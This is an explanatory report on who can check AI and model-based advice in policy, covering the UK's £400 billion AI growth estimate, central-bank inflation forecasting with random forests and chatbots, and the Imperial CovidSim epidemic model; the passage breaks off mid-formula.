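# AI advice in climate, health and economic policy: who is able to check it

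## How AI advice reaches a minister, and what checking it means

Governments have used mathematical models for decades to help them set interest rates, budgets, and policy on epidemics and emissions. More recently they have added machine-learning forecasts, and chatbots that summarise evidence and draft briefings. Ministers and officials still make the decisions, but how far they or anyone else can check the advice varies greatly between systems.

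In January 2025 the British government published a national plan for AI that put the gain from AI adoption at £400 billion by 2030. Ben Spencer, the opposition's spokesman on AI, asked in October 2026 what evidence supported this figure. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that it came from a 2023 report by the consultancy Public First, commissioned by Google. He added that the government's own central estimate was now £120 billion. He did not mention that Public First had used a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for part of the calculation. By then the figure had been in the plan for 21 months. Who could have checked it in that time, and what would they have needed?

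In this report, an AI advisory system is a machine-learning model, language model or other algorithmic tool whose output informs a policy decision that people formally make. A policy model is a mathematical representation of an economy, an epidemic or a climate that analysts use to estimate a policy's effects. Many policy models contain no AI. Machine learning means fitting a model's behaviour to data instead of having people write each rule. As Huq (2026) explains for lawyers in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, such systems find patterns in old cases and apply them to new ones, so their reliability depends on the data, the design and the testing. A language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from text and can answer questions, summarise and draft.

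Policy advice differs from automated decisions about individuals, such as a computer's refusal of a benefit claim. Since February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data-protection law has given people rights over significant decisions that are based on their personal data and made by a machine alone. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq points out that these safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. They do not cover a growth forecast that a minister reads before choosing a policy, both because a person makes the decision and because the forecast usually does not concern anyone's personal data.

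### From 17,000 job tasks to the House of Commons

Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the plan, used the £400 billion figure to introduce and support a group of proposals for getting businesses to adopt AI. One was that the government should appoint "AI Sector Champions" in industries such as life sciences and financial services, who would draw up adoption plans.

The data came from O*NET, an American database that breaks about 800 occupations into 17,000 work tasks. The British estimate was therefore based on descriptions of American jobs. Anyone can look up O*NET, so people can still check that choice.

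According to the six-step note on method in *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), Public First then had a language model classify every task and judge how likely AI was to cut the time it takes by at least half. Public First chose that threshold, which excludes a task whose time AI would cut by only a third. The consultancy offers data tables for download, but in the note it did not identify the language model or give the instructions it used, so an outsider with only the note could not rerun this step. It also did not mention any human check on the 17,000 ratings there.

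Public First's analysts then chose to weight the tasks by importance, frequency and relevance, add them up using American employment and wages, and convert the results to British occupations with their own matching table. They also assumed that the full economic effect would take 10 to 20 years to arrive, which means between 2033 and 2043, counting from 2023. A figure for 2030 needs a further assumption about how much of the gain comes early, and the note gives no number for that.

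Other analysts made different choices and reached a much lower figure. In *Productivity boost from Generative AI could add £31 billion of GDP* (June 2023), the accountancy firm KPMG estimated that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) could perform about 2.5% of tasks, raising productivity by 1.2%, or £31 billion a year at 2022 levels of output. Public First measured "value" by 2030, so the thirteenfold gap does not show exactly how far the two firms disagreed. Still, a reader who saw only the £400 billion figure would not have known that published estimates varied so widely.

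The wording then changed in the written briefing. Public First had estimated that generative AI tools could create over £400 billion in value, and Google's summary, *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), included the qualifier "under the right conditions". Clifford wrote in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* that AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030". His version dropped the qualifier, changed generative AI to AI in general, and changed value to growth. The sentence doesn't indicate who paid for the estimate, but footnote 19 gives Public First's name and the title of its report, so an official who followed it could have found out within minutes.

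Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, endorsed the plan in the UK government's formal response and promised to take its recommendations forward. At this stage a minister has a sentence and a footnote number, and would have to go back through several documents to find the task ratings, the 50% threshold and the adoption assumption. Officials kept using the figure, for instance in a UK government press release about training, *AI apprenticeship to close digital skills gap holding back millions of workers*. This case is unusually easy to trace because the plan was a public document. An ordinary submission to a minister is confidential, so an outsider could not follow the chain into the department.

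Finally, in Parliament, Spencer asked for the evidence and for publication of the underlying analysis. Narayan answered that the analysis was already public and gave newer estimates, all "hugely uncertain", of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points on productivity growth, equivalent to £55–140 billion of extra output in 2030. Stan (2026) noted in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that Narayan did not withdraw the old figure.

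Even the replacement, a percentage range, reached the Commons without its source. Narayan described it as the government's assessment, but the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* credits it to the OECD, the research body and forum of mostly rich countries.

### Four uses, with different holds on the decision

An AI advisory system can measure present conditions, forecast, rank options, or draft the advice itself. Its influence tends to grow in that order.

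Measurement leaves people the most room to decide. The language model rated job tasks, for example, but Public First decided what followed from the ratings. Forecasting leaves less room because a forecast includes assumptions about how people will behave, though its reader still chooses what to do about it. The £400 billion figure was a forecast, and so is the output of the European Central Bank's machine-learning model of inflation.

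Ranking moves part of that choice into the system. To rank school closures above or below a limit on gatherings, somebody has to decide how much lost schooling is worth one avoided death, and a minister who sees only the ranked list does not see that trade-off. Drafting moves the most, because it determines which facts, options and objections the document includes. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes this point about the chatbots that some ministries now give their officials, noting that producing an answer involves selecting what to show, what to omit and what to present as consensus.

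The order is only a tendency. If a government has promised restrictions once infections pass a fixed level, the infection figures largely determine the decision, and a well-written briefing drafted by AI may change nothing.

### Why "a human decides" settles so little

Governments often answer worries about AI advice by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This establishes who is responsible, but not how much the system influenced the decision. A better test is whether the decision would have changed if the system's output had been different.

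The test can be impossible to apply from outside. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs at rates that looked odd, including high rates on very poor countries. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the rates, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. An official may have asked a chatbot, but AlgorithmWatch, which recounts the episode, concedes that nobody can prove the link.

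An estimate can also have less influence on policy than it appears to. The British government's estimate of the gain from AI fell by 70%, from £400 billion to £120 billion, but ministers kept working with the sector champions. A gain of £120 billion may be reason enough to continue, but more likely the estimate mattered much more for presenting the policy than for choosing it.

Requiring officials to review what a machine produces is not enough either. In an answer in June 2026, Ian Murray, then a technology minister, described the British rules for AI-drafted ministerial submissions (Parallel Parliament, *Ministers*, 2026). Officials must read the draft, make sure it is accurate and relevant, and check that all sources are verified. The £400 billion figure would very probably have passed these checks, because the source was real and the figure matched it. The method behind the figure was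 wrong, or at least debatable, and so was the omission of words that had originally accompanied it. AlgorithmWatch similarly objects that someone can technically satisfy a demand for a "human in the loop" by skimming a text and approving it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes skimming more likely.

English courts require more. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered an education secretary's order that Tameside council go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed, and thought he had not. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the same duty should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. That would be an improvement, but a limited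 one, because judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

### What a checker needs

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, proposed a definition of accountability in 2007 that helps identify what is missing. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, but if none are possible, the actor is only supplying information.

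Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Public First's method had been online since 2023, but nobody in government had to defend the figure to Parliament until Spencer asked.

Bovens was writing about European institutions, and his definition does not specify what a forum needs to do its part, but four conditions follow from it fairly directly. The forum needs the skill to understand the system, so that it can ask useful questions, and access to the system's workings, so that it can test the explanation. It needs independence from the system's makers and users, or its judgement carries no weight. It also needs the power to compel answers, or the actor can ignore it. Full scrutiny means examining a recommendation closely enough to find its errors and hidden choices, and being able to make someone answer for them.

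The UK government announced a report on AI training by Skills England, a government agency, under the headline *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*. The £400 billion was an estimate of what AI might add to the economy, not of the skills shortage. Whoever approved the headline did not catch the error, possibly through haste or ignorance.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts and get more ideas. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom-of-information request for the prompts he had written in his official capacity, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements may be true if "function" is read narrowly enough, but outsiders cannot see what he asked or how the chatbots answered.

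The £400 billion estimate was itself weak on independence. Google sells generative AI and paid for the report, which includes Google's suggestions for government policy, such as more public computing capacity and "pro-innovation" regulation. Public First said that the estimates were its own and that Google had supplied no additional data, and there is no evidence of impropriety. But a ministry that takes its headline number from a report commissioned by a seller needs someone with no stake in the result to check it before it goes into a national plan.

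Bovens observes that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the heads of the agencies involved. Spencer, acting alone as a member of parliament, got an answer to his question within three weeks, but it left the old figure unchanged.

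## AI in interest-rate and budget decisions

Nobody can check the £400 billion estimate against the facts before 2030. AI advice on interest rates is easier to check than most because an inflation forecast can be compared with actual inflation within a year or so. Central banks need such forecasts because a change in interest rates takes time to affect prices.

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area. Most of its forecasting models were linear, according to a 2021 review of its strategy, meaning that a one-point rise in wage growth always adds the same amount to inflation. But firms may change their prices much faster after a large shock than after a small one. *Forecasting euro area inflation with machine learning models* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2023) describes a quantile regression forest, a machine-learning model that does not assume linearity. Lenza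 and Paredes work at the ECB, and Moutachaker at INSEE, the French statistics office. The ECB has used the model since the end of 2022 for its short-term inflation forecast and to judge how likely inflation is to come out above or below the staff's main projection.

### From past months to a range of likely inflation

The data are in a table with one row for each past month. Each row lists about 60 indicators, such as wages, unemployment, interest rates and firms' pricing plans, along with inflation three, six, nine or twelve months later. The builders chose the indicators themselves, based on the Phillips curve, the theory that prices rise faster when unemployment is low.

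An algorithm then grows a "tree". It first finds the indicator and cut-off that best separate months followed by high inflation from months followed by low inflation. For example, it might split the months by whether wages were growing faster than 3%, then split the fast-growth group by how many firms planned to raise prices. It keeps splitting until only small groups are left. To make a forecast, an analyst enters today's values and follows the branches to the group of past months that most resemble the present by that tree's tests.

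A single tree usually forecasts badly because it fits chance patterns in past data as closely as lasting ones, as Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2025) explain in *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking*. The algorithm therefore grows many different trees. It fits each tree to a random resample of the months and considers only a random subset of the indicators at each split, so the chance patterns tend to cancel out across the trees.

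An ordinary random forest averages its trees' predictions into one number. The quantile version keeps the whole spread of past outcomes. Each past month $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, which is larger the more often that month lands in the same group as the present. The estimated probability that inflation will be no higher than some level $q$ is the total weight of the months after which it was no higher than $q$:

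$$\hat F(q) = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}(\pi_i \le q)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the inflation that followed month $i$, and the last term equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise.

Suppose for simplicity that ten past months share the weight equally, and that inflation afterwards was 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.6%. ECB staff show the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which here is 1.8% to 2.9%. If the model is sound, inflation should fall within such a range about two times in three. A staff projection of 1.9% would be near the bottom of the range, so the staff would describe an "upside risk", meaning that inflation may well be higher than they project.

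Every number in the range is a past outcome. In this example, the forest could not have forecast 4%, whatever the values of the indicators.

### The builders mark their own model

*Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) compares the forest's ranges for 2025 with the official staff projections for core inflation, which leaves out energy and food. In the second and fourth quarters, the range lay mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation then came in 0.2 percentage points above the projection. In the other two quarters, the projection was closer to both the middle of the range and the outcome.

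This is encouraging but weak evidence. Lenza and Paredes, who built the forest, are two of the four authors. There were only two warnings that year, and a coin toss would have had a one-in-four chance of getting the direction right both times.

The forest's estimate for the first quarter of 2025 came in three versions, dated 17 October, 29 November and 28 January. The staff make their projection only once a quarter, using information from around the middle of the quarter, so the last version drew on data that the staff did not have. A fair comparison would use the version from the same date as the projection. The comparison also covers inflation at most a few months ahead, whereas the ECB's mandate is for price stability over the medium term.

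The forest's results over a longer period are less impressive. In their 2023 article, Lenza and colleagues tested it on data from 2002 to 2022, training it only on earlier months for each forecast. It was slightly more accurate than a good linear model for core inflation. For headline inflation, which includes energy and food, it did better in the low-inflation years before and during the pandemic, and worse during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Professional forecasters were more accurate than the forest one year ahead, but less accurate at shorter horizons. Lenza and colleagues concluded that the forest should complement the older models, not replace them.

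They also had no database of the figures as they stood at the time, so the test used some numbers that statisticians had since corrected. Many of the indicators are published quickly and never revised, which limits this problem. The builders have separately studied the forest's real-time warnings from late 2022 to the end of 2024, so 2025 is not quite its only live trial. But an independent assessment would be more useful than another by the builders.

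The forest's forecasts closely tracked the staff's own. Its builders take this as a sign that the staff's judgement already captures some of what linear models miss. The similarity also makes the forest less useful as a check than its novelty suggests, because two forecasts that resemble each other for 20 years will probably miss the same things.

### The Czech bank's chatbots, forest and governor

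The Czech National Bank has made bolder claims for AI, after a bad experience with its older model. When Aleš Michl became governor in July 2022, inflation was 17.5% and the bank's interest rate was 7%. The bank's main policy model, a set of equations for how households, firms and the central bank behave, known as a DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model, implied raising the rate to 8%, 9%, 10% or more. Michl (2026), in *Governor’s Lecture at MIT*, recounts that the board kept the rate at 7%, partly because the model ignored firms' switch to borrowing in euros, which had made Czech interest rates less effective. By February 2024 inflation was back at the 2% target.

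That doesn't prove the board right. Michl himself cites research by staff at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, which attributes 85% of the fluctuation in Czech inflation to global factors, and global prices had eased by then. But the model's equations set out how interest rates were supposed to work, so the board could point out what was missing. A board has much less to dispute in a random forest, because nobody has written down a mechanism.

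Chatbots give it less still. In early 2025 the bank tried two of them, OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2, on past inflation. For each quarter from the start of 2019, the staff told the chatbot to imagine that it stood at that date, with no later information, and to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* gives the errors in percentage points, as a root mean squared error, an average that penalises large misses more heavily:

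| Period | The bank's main model | OpenAI o1 | Market analysts | Grok 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable inflation | 0.79 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| High inflation | 8.41 | 7.94 | 9.99 | 9.05 |
| Return to target | 0.50 | 1.81 | 2.31 | 3.45 |
| All quarters, 2020–24 | 5.48 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 6.19 |

A general-purpose chatbot was more accurate overall than the central bank, but the comparison covers only 19 forecasts, and the eight quarters of high inflation account for about 95% of o1's total squared error. The overall ranking therefore depends almost entirely on which forecasts missed the surge by least, and all of them missed it by about 8 to 10 points. Once inflation was falling, the bank's own model was far more accurate than either chatbot.

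A more serious problem is that telling a chatbot to ignore later events does not remove what it has learned about them. Both systems were trained on text written after prices had started to soar. The bank was impressed that o1 predicted that inflation would keep rising in 2021, when market analysts thought the rise was temporary, but o1 could have drawn on later text to make that prediction. It clearly did not just reproduce the actual figures, or it would not have been 8 points out. Still, even a slight influence from later text would be enough to explain its lead of 0.2 points over the bank's model. The only reliable test is to record a chatbot's forecasts now and compare them with what happens.

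The bank also reported that it could not tell what the chatbots assumed about interest rates or the exchange rate, and that their answers are hard to reproduce because they contain a random element. It concluded that such systems can support analysts but not yet replace the usual methods.

A year later the bank published its own forest model. In *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026) adapted the ECB's design to a small economy, using 72 indicators, including many from Germany. For the single best forecast, they replaced the middle of the forest's range with a weighted average of five points across it. Each month the method resets the weights to those that would have worked best over the previous 12 months, with recent months counting most. If inflation keeps coming in above the middle of the range, the forecast shifts upwards.

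The gains in accuracy are modest. Three months ahead, the typical error in forecasting monthly inflation was 0.669 points, compared with 0.710 for the best simple linear model. Twelve months ahead, one of the linear models was very slightly better.

In 2021–23, however, inflation rose above even the forest's 90% range. The forest had learned from years of low and stable inflation, so it had no similar months to weight, which is the limit implied by the arithmetic above. Blaha and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the ranges widened once the surge had entered the data. They also suggest that the model is now well prepared for high inflation, but their evidence is an analysis of the same months it learned from. Validating the model would require data that wasn't used to build it. A forest is likely to be least useful to a board in unprecedented conditions, when the board will most want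 help.

Michl, one of the four authors, told his audience at MIT that the forest "is not a black box". He was referring to Shapley values, a technique that breaks each forecast down into contributions from the indicators. It adds an indicator to many different combinations of the others, measures how far the forecast moves each time, and takes the average. The contributions of all the indicators add up to the forecast, and they show which groups of indicators push it up or down. Michl also said that the technique helps the bank see what it can and cannot influence. The paper does not support that, because it describes the contributions as descriptive, not causal, and the builders of the ECB's model give the same warning about theirs. For example, the technique may show that food prices account for much of a forecast, but it does not show how a higher interest rate would affect food prices.

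The bank describes its paper series as internationally refereed, but the only reviewer named in the paper works for the bank, so he was reviewing a paper by his own governor.

In November 2026 the governor made a stronger claim, that the bank's AI estimates economic growth about as accurately as its economists do. Official GDP figures arrive late, so central banks estimate the current quarter from faster data such as electricity use and truck traffic. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank has compared two such estimates since 2023, both made on the same day from the same data. Its economists, using all the bank's models and their own judgement, were off by 0.21 percentage points on average, while a single random forest of 1,000 trees, run without human intervention, was off by 0.22. Michl expects the AI to be more accurate than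 the economists soon.

This is a better test than the one with the chatbots because the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known. However, it covers at most about 15 quarters, none with a shock like those of 2020 or 2022. And if the forest was among the models the economists consulted, their forecasts were not fully independent of it. The result still matters for scrutiny because if judgement adds almost nothing to accuracy in ordinary times, a bank will find it hard to justify paying the people who exercise it, and they are the ones who would notice when conditions become unusual. The same bank now uses AI to help write the code for its forecasting models, so a checker may have to examine that code as well.

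### What the Bank of England opened, and what it did not

The Bank of England uses AI at an earlier stage, to measure the economy. Huw Pill, its chief economist, said in an interview that the Bank uses AI models to turn company reports, survey answers and conversations between businesses and the Bank's regional agents into numbers (Moneyfacts, *Huw Pill warns economy is getting tougher to predict*, 2026). These measurements are harder for outsiders to check than a forecast. Anyone can compare an inflation forecast with the official figure, but there is no official figure for how pessimistic businesses sounded, and the conversations are presumably confidential.

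The Bank has become much more open about its forecasts after making large errors. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecasts. In July 2023 its governing body, the Court, asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to lead an independent review. Bernanke had the skill and access that outsiders usually lack. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), found out-of-date software and "material under-investment", according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*. It also found that staff were often too busy producing the next quarterly forecast to repair the models behind it. Even an institution with many economists can therefore lack the time to check its own tools. Bernanke could only make recommendations, but the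 Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12.

One recommendation was that staff should regularly identify significant forecast errors and their sources. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in January, is part of the response. Staff compared the Bank's past forecasts of inflation, growth, wages and unemployment with those of outside forecasters and several simpler models, giving each model only the data available at the time. None of the alternatives would have done better over the past decade. The staff also found that the Bank had predicted too much unemployment since 2015 and that its inflation and wage forecasts were repeatedly too low after 2022.

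The staff then reran the forecast as if the Bank had known about later events, to separate bad luck from bad modelling. Energy prices explain about half of the peak error in the inflation forecast, and other global factors explain most of the rest. These factors do not fully explain why inflation then stayed high for so long, and the staff are more willing to blame the models for that. This admission is more useful than an average error because it shows where to look for faults in the models.

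The Bank published the data and code along with the results, and anyone can download the software. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry and colleagues, 2026) documents the method. Academics and other outside experts discussed it at a forum in Leeds in April 2026. According to *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (Lloyd, Moreira and Zacek, 2026), the participants praised the code but also pressed for better tests on small samples, which is reasonable given that a forecaster produces only four forecasts a year.

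The code scores forecasts but does not produce them, so an outsider can check the Bank's scoring of its own forecasts but cannot rerun a forecast, let alone the AI reading of the agents' conversations. The BIS has gone further with a forecasting model of its own. *BISTRO* comes with ready-made scripts that let people upload their own data and generate forecasts. A central bank could not offer this for a model that relies on confidential data, but it could for one like the ECB's, if most of the indicators are public.

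Access to a forecast also does not help readers much unless they know its assumptions. The Bank of England takes the future path of interest rates from financial markets, and the government's tax and spending plans from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent budget forecaster. The Bank explains that these two inputs can contradict each other. If investors expect a looser budget than ministers have announced, they will also expect higher interest rates. The Bank puts the higher rates into its forecast without the looser budget that caused them, which then shows weaker growth than anyone expects. Machine learning does not remove this kind of problem, and a minister who reads only the growth figure will not see it.

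### Following the analysis back from the decision

Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that if AI shapes the evidence that reaches a rate-setting committee, it isn't enough for the committee to answer for its decision. A system that influences which risks a bank takes seriously has affected the outcome before anybody votes. The committee remains formally responsible, but responsibility for the reasoning can get lost among models, technical teams and policymakers. She proposes that accountability "move upstream". Where AI plays a material part in an analysis, the bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it.

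The ECB does fairly well on the first of these. Philip Lane, a member of its Executive Board, has shown the forest's output in speeches, including one in October 2024 that compared its forecasts with staff projections and market prices. The builders have also been open about its limitations. Neither they nor their colleagues have named anyone who reviews its output before each meeting, though such reviewers may well exist.

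In two quarters of 2025, the forest's range sat mostly or entirely above the staff projection. If the dates followed the same pattern as in the first quarter, the staff had an early version of the range before they settled on their number. They may have had good reasons to stay below it, or they may have given it little thought. Arce and colleagues show that the forest's warnings were right, but do not report what anyone did about them. So an outsider cannot tell whether a different output would have changed the decision, even though this is one of the better-documented AI advisory systems in government.

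Mustacchi arguably asks more of machines than anybody asks of people. An analyst with the same data and code can rerun a forest, but not the judgement of staff who adjust a projection because it looks too low to them, so the forest is more traceable in that respect. This is a reason to record the judgement as well, while continuing to record the machine's part. That record will matter more if such models reduce the need for expert judgement, which Arce and colleagues suggest in a footnote may happen.

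Mustacchi wants the bank to be able to reconstruct every technical output, but she does not want all of them to be public. Her proposal's own weakness is that it produces an account without guaranteeing what Bovens calls a forum, a body to hear that account. For the ECB, that forum would mainly be the European Parliament, to which it already has to explain its decisions.

### Budgets, where no answer arrives

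AI is also used in budget work, though much less is on record about it. The UK Treasury has a chatbot for its officials, HMT-GPT, which runs on Claude and ChatGPT. The Treasury also reportedly used AI on departments' bids in the 2025 Spending Review, which set their budgets for several years. That claim deserves little weight without the Treasury's own account of what it did.

If the report is right, the Treasury's use of a language model on spending bids is harder to check than anything the central banks do. Inflation for the second quarter of 2025 was known a few weeks after the quarter ended, and it showed that the ECB staff's forecast had been too low. By contrast, if a language model summarises a flood-defence proposal badly and the Treasury turns it down, the defences are not built, and nobody finds out what they would have been worth. The errors that come to light will mostly be in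 successful bids, so the Treasury would get a misleading picture of how well the system works.

Mustacchi's kind of record is more valuable for a budget than for an interest rate, because a budget produces no later figure to check the advice against. The record would have to include the bids, the instructions officials gave the system, what the system wrote, and whether an official read the full bid before deciding. Departments would be well placed to check the summaries, since each knows its own bid thoroughly and has a strong reason to complain if it is summarised badly. They can do this only if the Treasury shows them what the system wrote.

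## Epidemic models and risk scores in health policy

Epidemic forecasts are harder to check than inflation forecasts, because a government that believes a forecast of many deaths will act to prevent them. On 16 March 2020 a team led by Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if nobody responded to the virus. A week later the country went into lockdown, so nobody can know how accurate that figure was. A checker therefore has to examine the assumptions, the code, and how much the projection changes when the assumptions change.

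Ferguson wrote the original version of the team's model, CovidSim, more than 13 years earlier to study flu pandemics. CovidSim contains no machine learning, but outsiders have examined it unusually thoroughly, so it is a good example of what checking an urgent policy model involves.

### How contacts become deaths

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of individual people. The program builds an artificial population from census data and assigns people to households, schools and workplaces. An infected person can pass the virus on at home, at school or work, or through random contact in the community, where the chance of infection depends on distance. With the team's settings, home, school or work, and the community each accounted for about a third of infections. Some of the infected go to hospital, some of those need intensive care, and some die. The program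 simulates the epidemic step by step and adds up the deaths.

An important setting is $R_0$, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. The team chose 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, $z$, satisfies

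$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

With an $R_0$ of 2.4 and no control measures, a simple model in which everyone mixes at random predicts that 88% of the population will eventually be infected. CovidSim gave 81%, presumably because its simulated people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, who may already have had the virus.

An adviser could roughly check the headline figure by hand. Great Britain had about 65 million people. If 81% of them caught the virus and 0.9% of those died, about 470,000 people would die. CovidSim's figure is a little higher, but the model uses a separate death rate for each age group, from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people aged 80 and over.

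The projection of 510,000 deaths depended heavily on the death rate, for which the team's 95% range was 0.4% to 1.4%. If deaths rise in proportion to that rate, the projection could have been between about 230,000 and 790,000, but the team gave no range for it.

To simulate a policy, the team changed the contact rates. Social distancing by the whole population, for example, meant 75% fewer contacts in the community, 25% fewer at work and 25% more at home. These percentages were assumptions, as no country had tried anything so disruptive for so long. The projected deaths over two years were as follows, if distancing and closures start whenever intensive care units diagnose 60 new cases in a week:

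| $R_0$ | No measures | Isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing | The same, plus school and university closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 47,000 | 5,600 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 62,000 | 6,900 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000 | 8,700 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000 | 12,000 |

Raising $R_0$ from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths by about a third with no measures in place, but more than doubles them with all the measures. So the figures were least certain for the policies the government was about to consider, although the ranking of the policies never changes.

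Ferguson and colleagues rejected a milder strategy, in which only people with symptoms, their households and the over-70s would reduce their contacts. It would have halved deaths to about 250,000, but patients would have needed at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as the country could provide. The team had reached this conclusion only "in the last few days", after experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimated demand for intensive care. They based the share of hospital patients who need intensive care on early reports passed on by a professor, and the share of intensive-care patients who die on expert clinical opinion. An intensive-care doctor could have questioned both inputs without reading the code.

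A minister who saw only the tables in Report 9 would learn how many lives each policy might save, but not its economic and ethical consequences, which the report explicitly left out.

### Checking the code after the decision

UK ministers saw the conclusions drawn from epidemic models but not the code. Their main scientific advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose official written output was its minutes. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), part of the public inquiry into the pandemic, reports that SAGE's chairs, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, also briefed the prime minister in person. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* states that all four UK governments knew up to 80% of people would catch the virus in a reasonable worst case, and it calls February 2020 "a lost month".

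Nobody outside the team could run CovidSim when Report 9 came out. *Better software, better COVID-19 research* (Jackson, 2020) quotes a tweet of 22 March in which Ferguson described CovidSim as "thousands of lines of undocumented C", a programming language, and said new users would need several days of training, which the team had no time to give. Microsoft and GitHub helped to rewrite the code, and the team released the new version in April. *Accuracy of COVID modeling code* (Rob, 2020), a message to a system-safety mailing list, dates the first public entry to 22 April, a month after the lockdown began.

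Many software engineers were appalled. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, collected their objections in Communications of the ACM. Much of the code had no explanatory comments, and the original was supposedly a single file of 15,000 lines. Critics also said that some assumptions appeared only in the code, so readers would have to work backwards to find them. Independent experts had not reviewed the report before it came out, and the published code was not the code that had produced it. The most serious complaint was that two runs with the same settings, including the "seed" that fixes the program's random choices, could give different results. David Davis, a member of parliament, complained of "secret and potentially flawed calculations". Ferguson answered that better engineering would have delayed the report.

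Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist, tested whether the results could be reproduced. He did this for CODECHECK, a project he co-founded that reruns the code behind scientific papers. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. According to the University of Cambridge, his output was identical to Ferguson's from the new code and mostly within 5% of the figures in Report 9. A random glitch is therefore very unlikely to have produced the main findings. However, Eglen used the rewritten code and Ferguson's own scripts for summarising the results. He did not review the epidemiology, so his test would not have detected a wrong death rate in the model.

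CODECHECK (2020) had certified the code for another British group's model by 9 April, seven weeks before it certified CovidSim, but this was still too late to inform the decision to lock down.

In February 2021, researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a sensitivity analysis of CovidSim to test how much the model's results depend on its assumptions. Reproducing the results does not show this. Of the 940 inputs they counted, the researchers varied 60 with the Imperial team's advice and found 19 that mattered most. They then varied all 19 together, running the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios with strict measures. Three inputs explained between half and two-thirds of the variation in deaths: how long people take to become infectious, how much distancing reduces contacts, and how soon people with symptoms isolate.

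In the stricter scenario, the inputs typically varied by about 20% from their averages, while the projected deaths varied by about 60%. The average projection was almost double the original, and a few runs gave totals five or six times the original. Even this wide range did not match the actual deaths. The study also held $R_0$ fixed within each scenario, so it did not capture all the uncertainty.

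That omission matters because *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* found that the model would have forecast the epidemic well with a higher initial $R_0$. Although it's easy to pick the right value afterwards, the finding suggests that the biggest problem was an input epidemiologists could have debated in March 2020, rather than the untidy code that got most of the attention.

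The sensitivity analysis of the Imperial model required a supercomputer, specialist software and the cooperation of the model's builders, and it came out 11 months after the lockdown decision. An opposition politician or a journalist could not have done it, but they could have asked the Imperial team for a table showing how projected deaths change with the assumed death rate, which would have taken very little time to produce.

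### One answer from several models

CovidSim was not the government's only epidemic model. SPI-M-O, SAGE's subgroup for modelling, brought together several university teams and agreed a common position. For the reproduction number $R$ (the average number of people each case was infecting at the time), it combined the teams' estimates with a statistical method called random-effects meta-analysis. If team $i$ has a standard error of $s_i$, its estimate gets the weight

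$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

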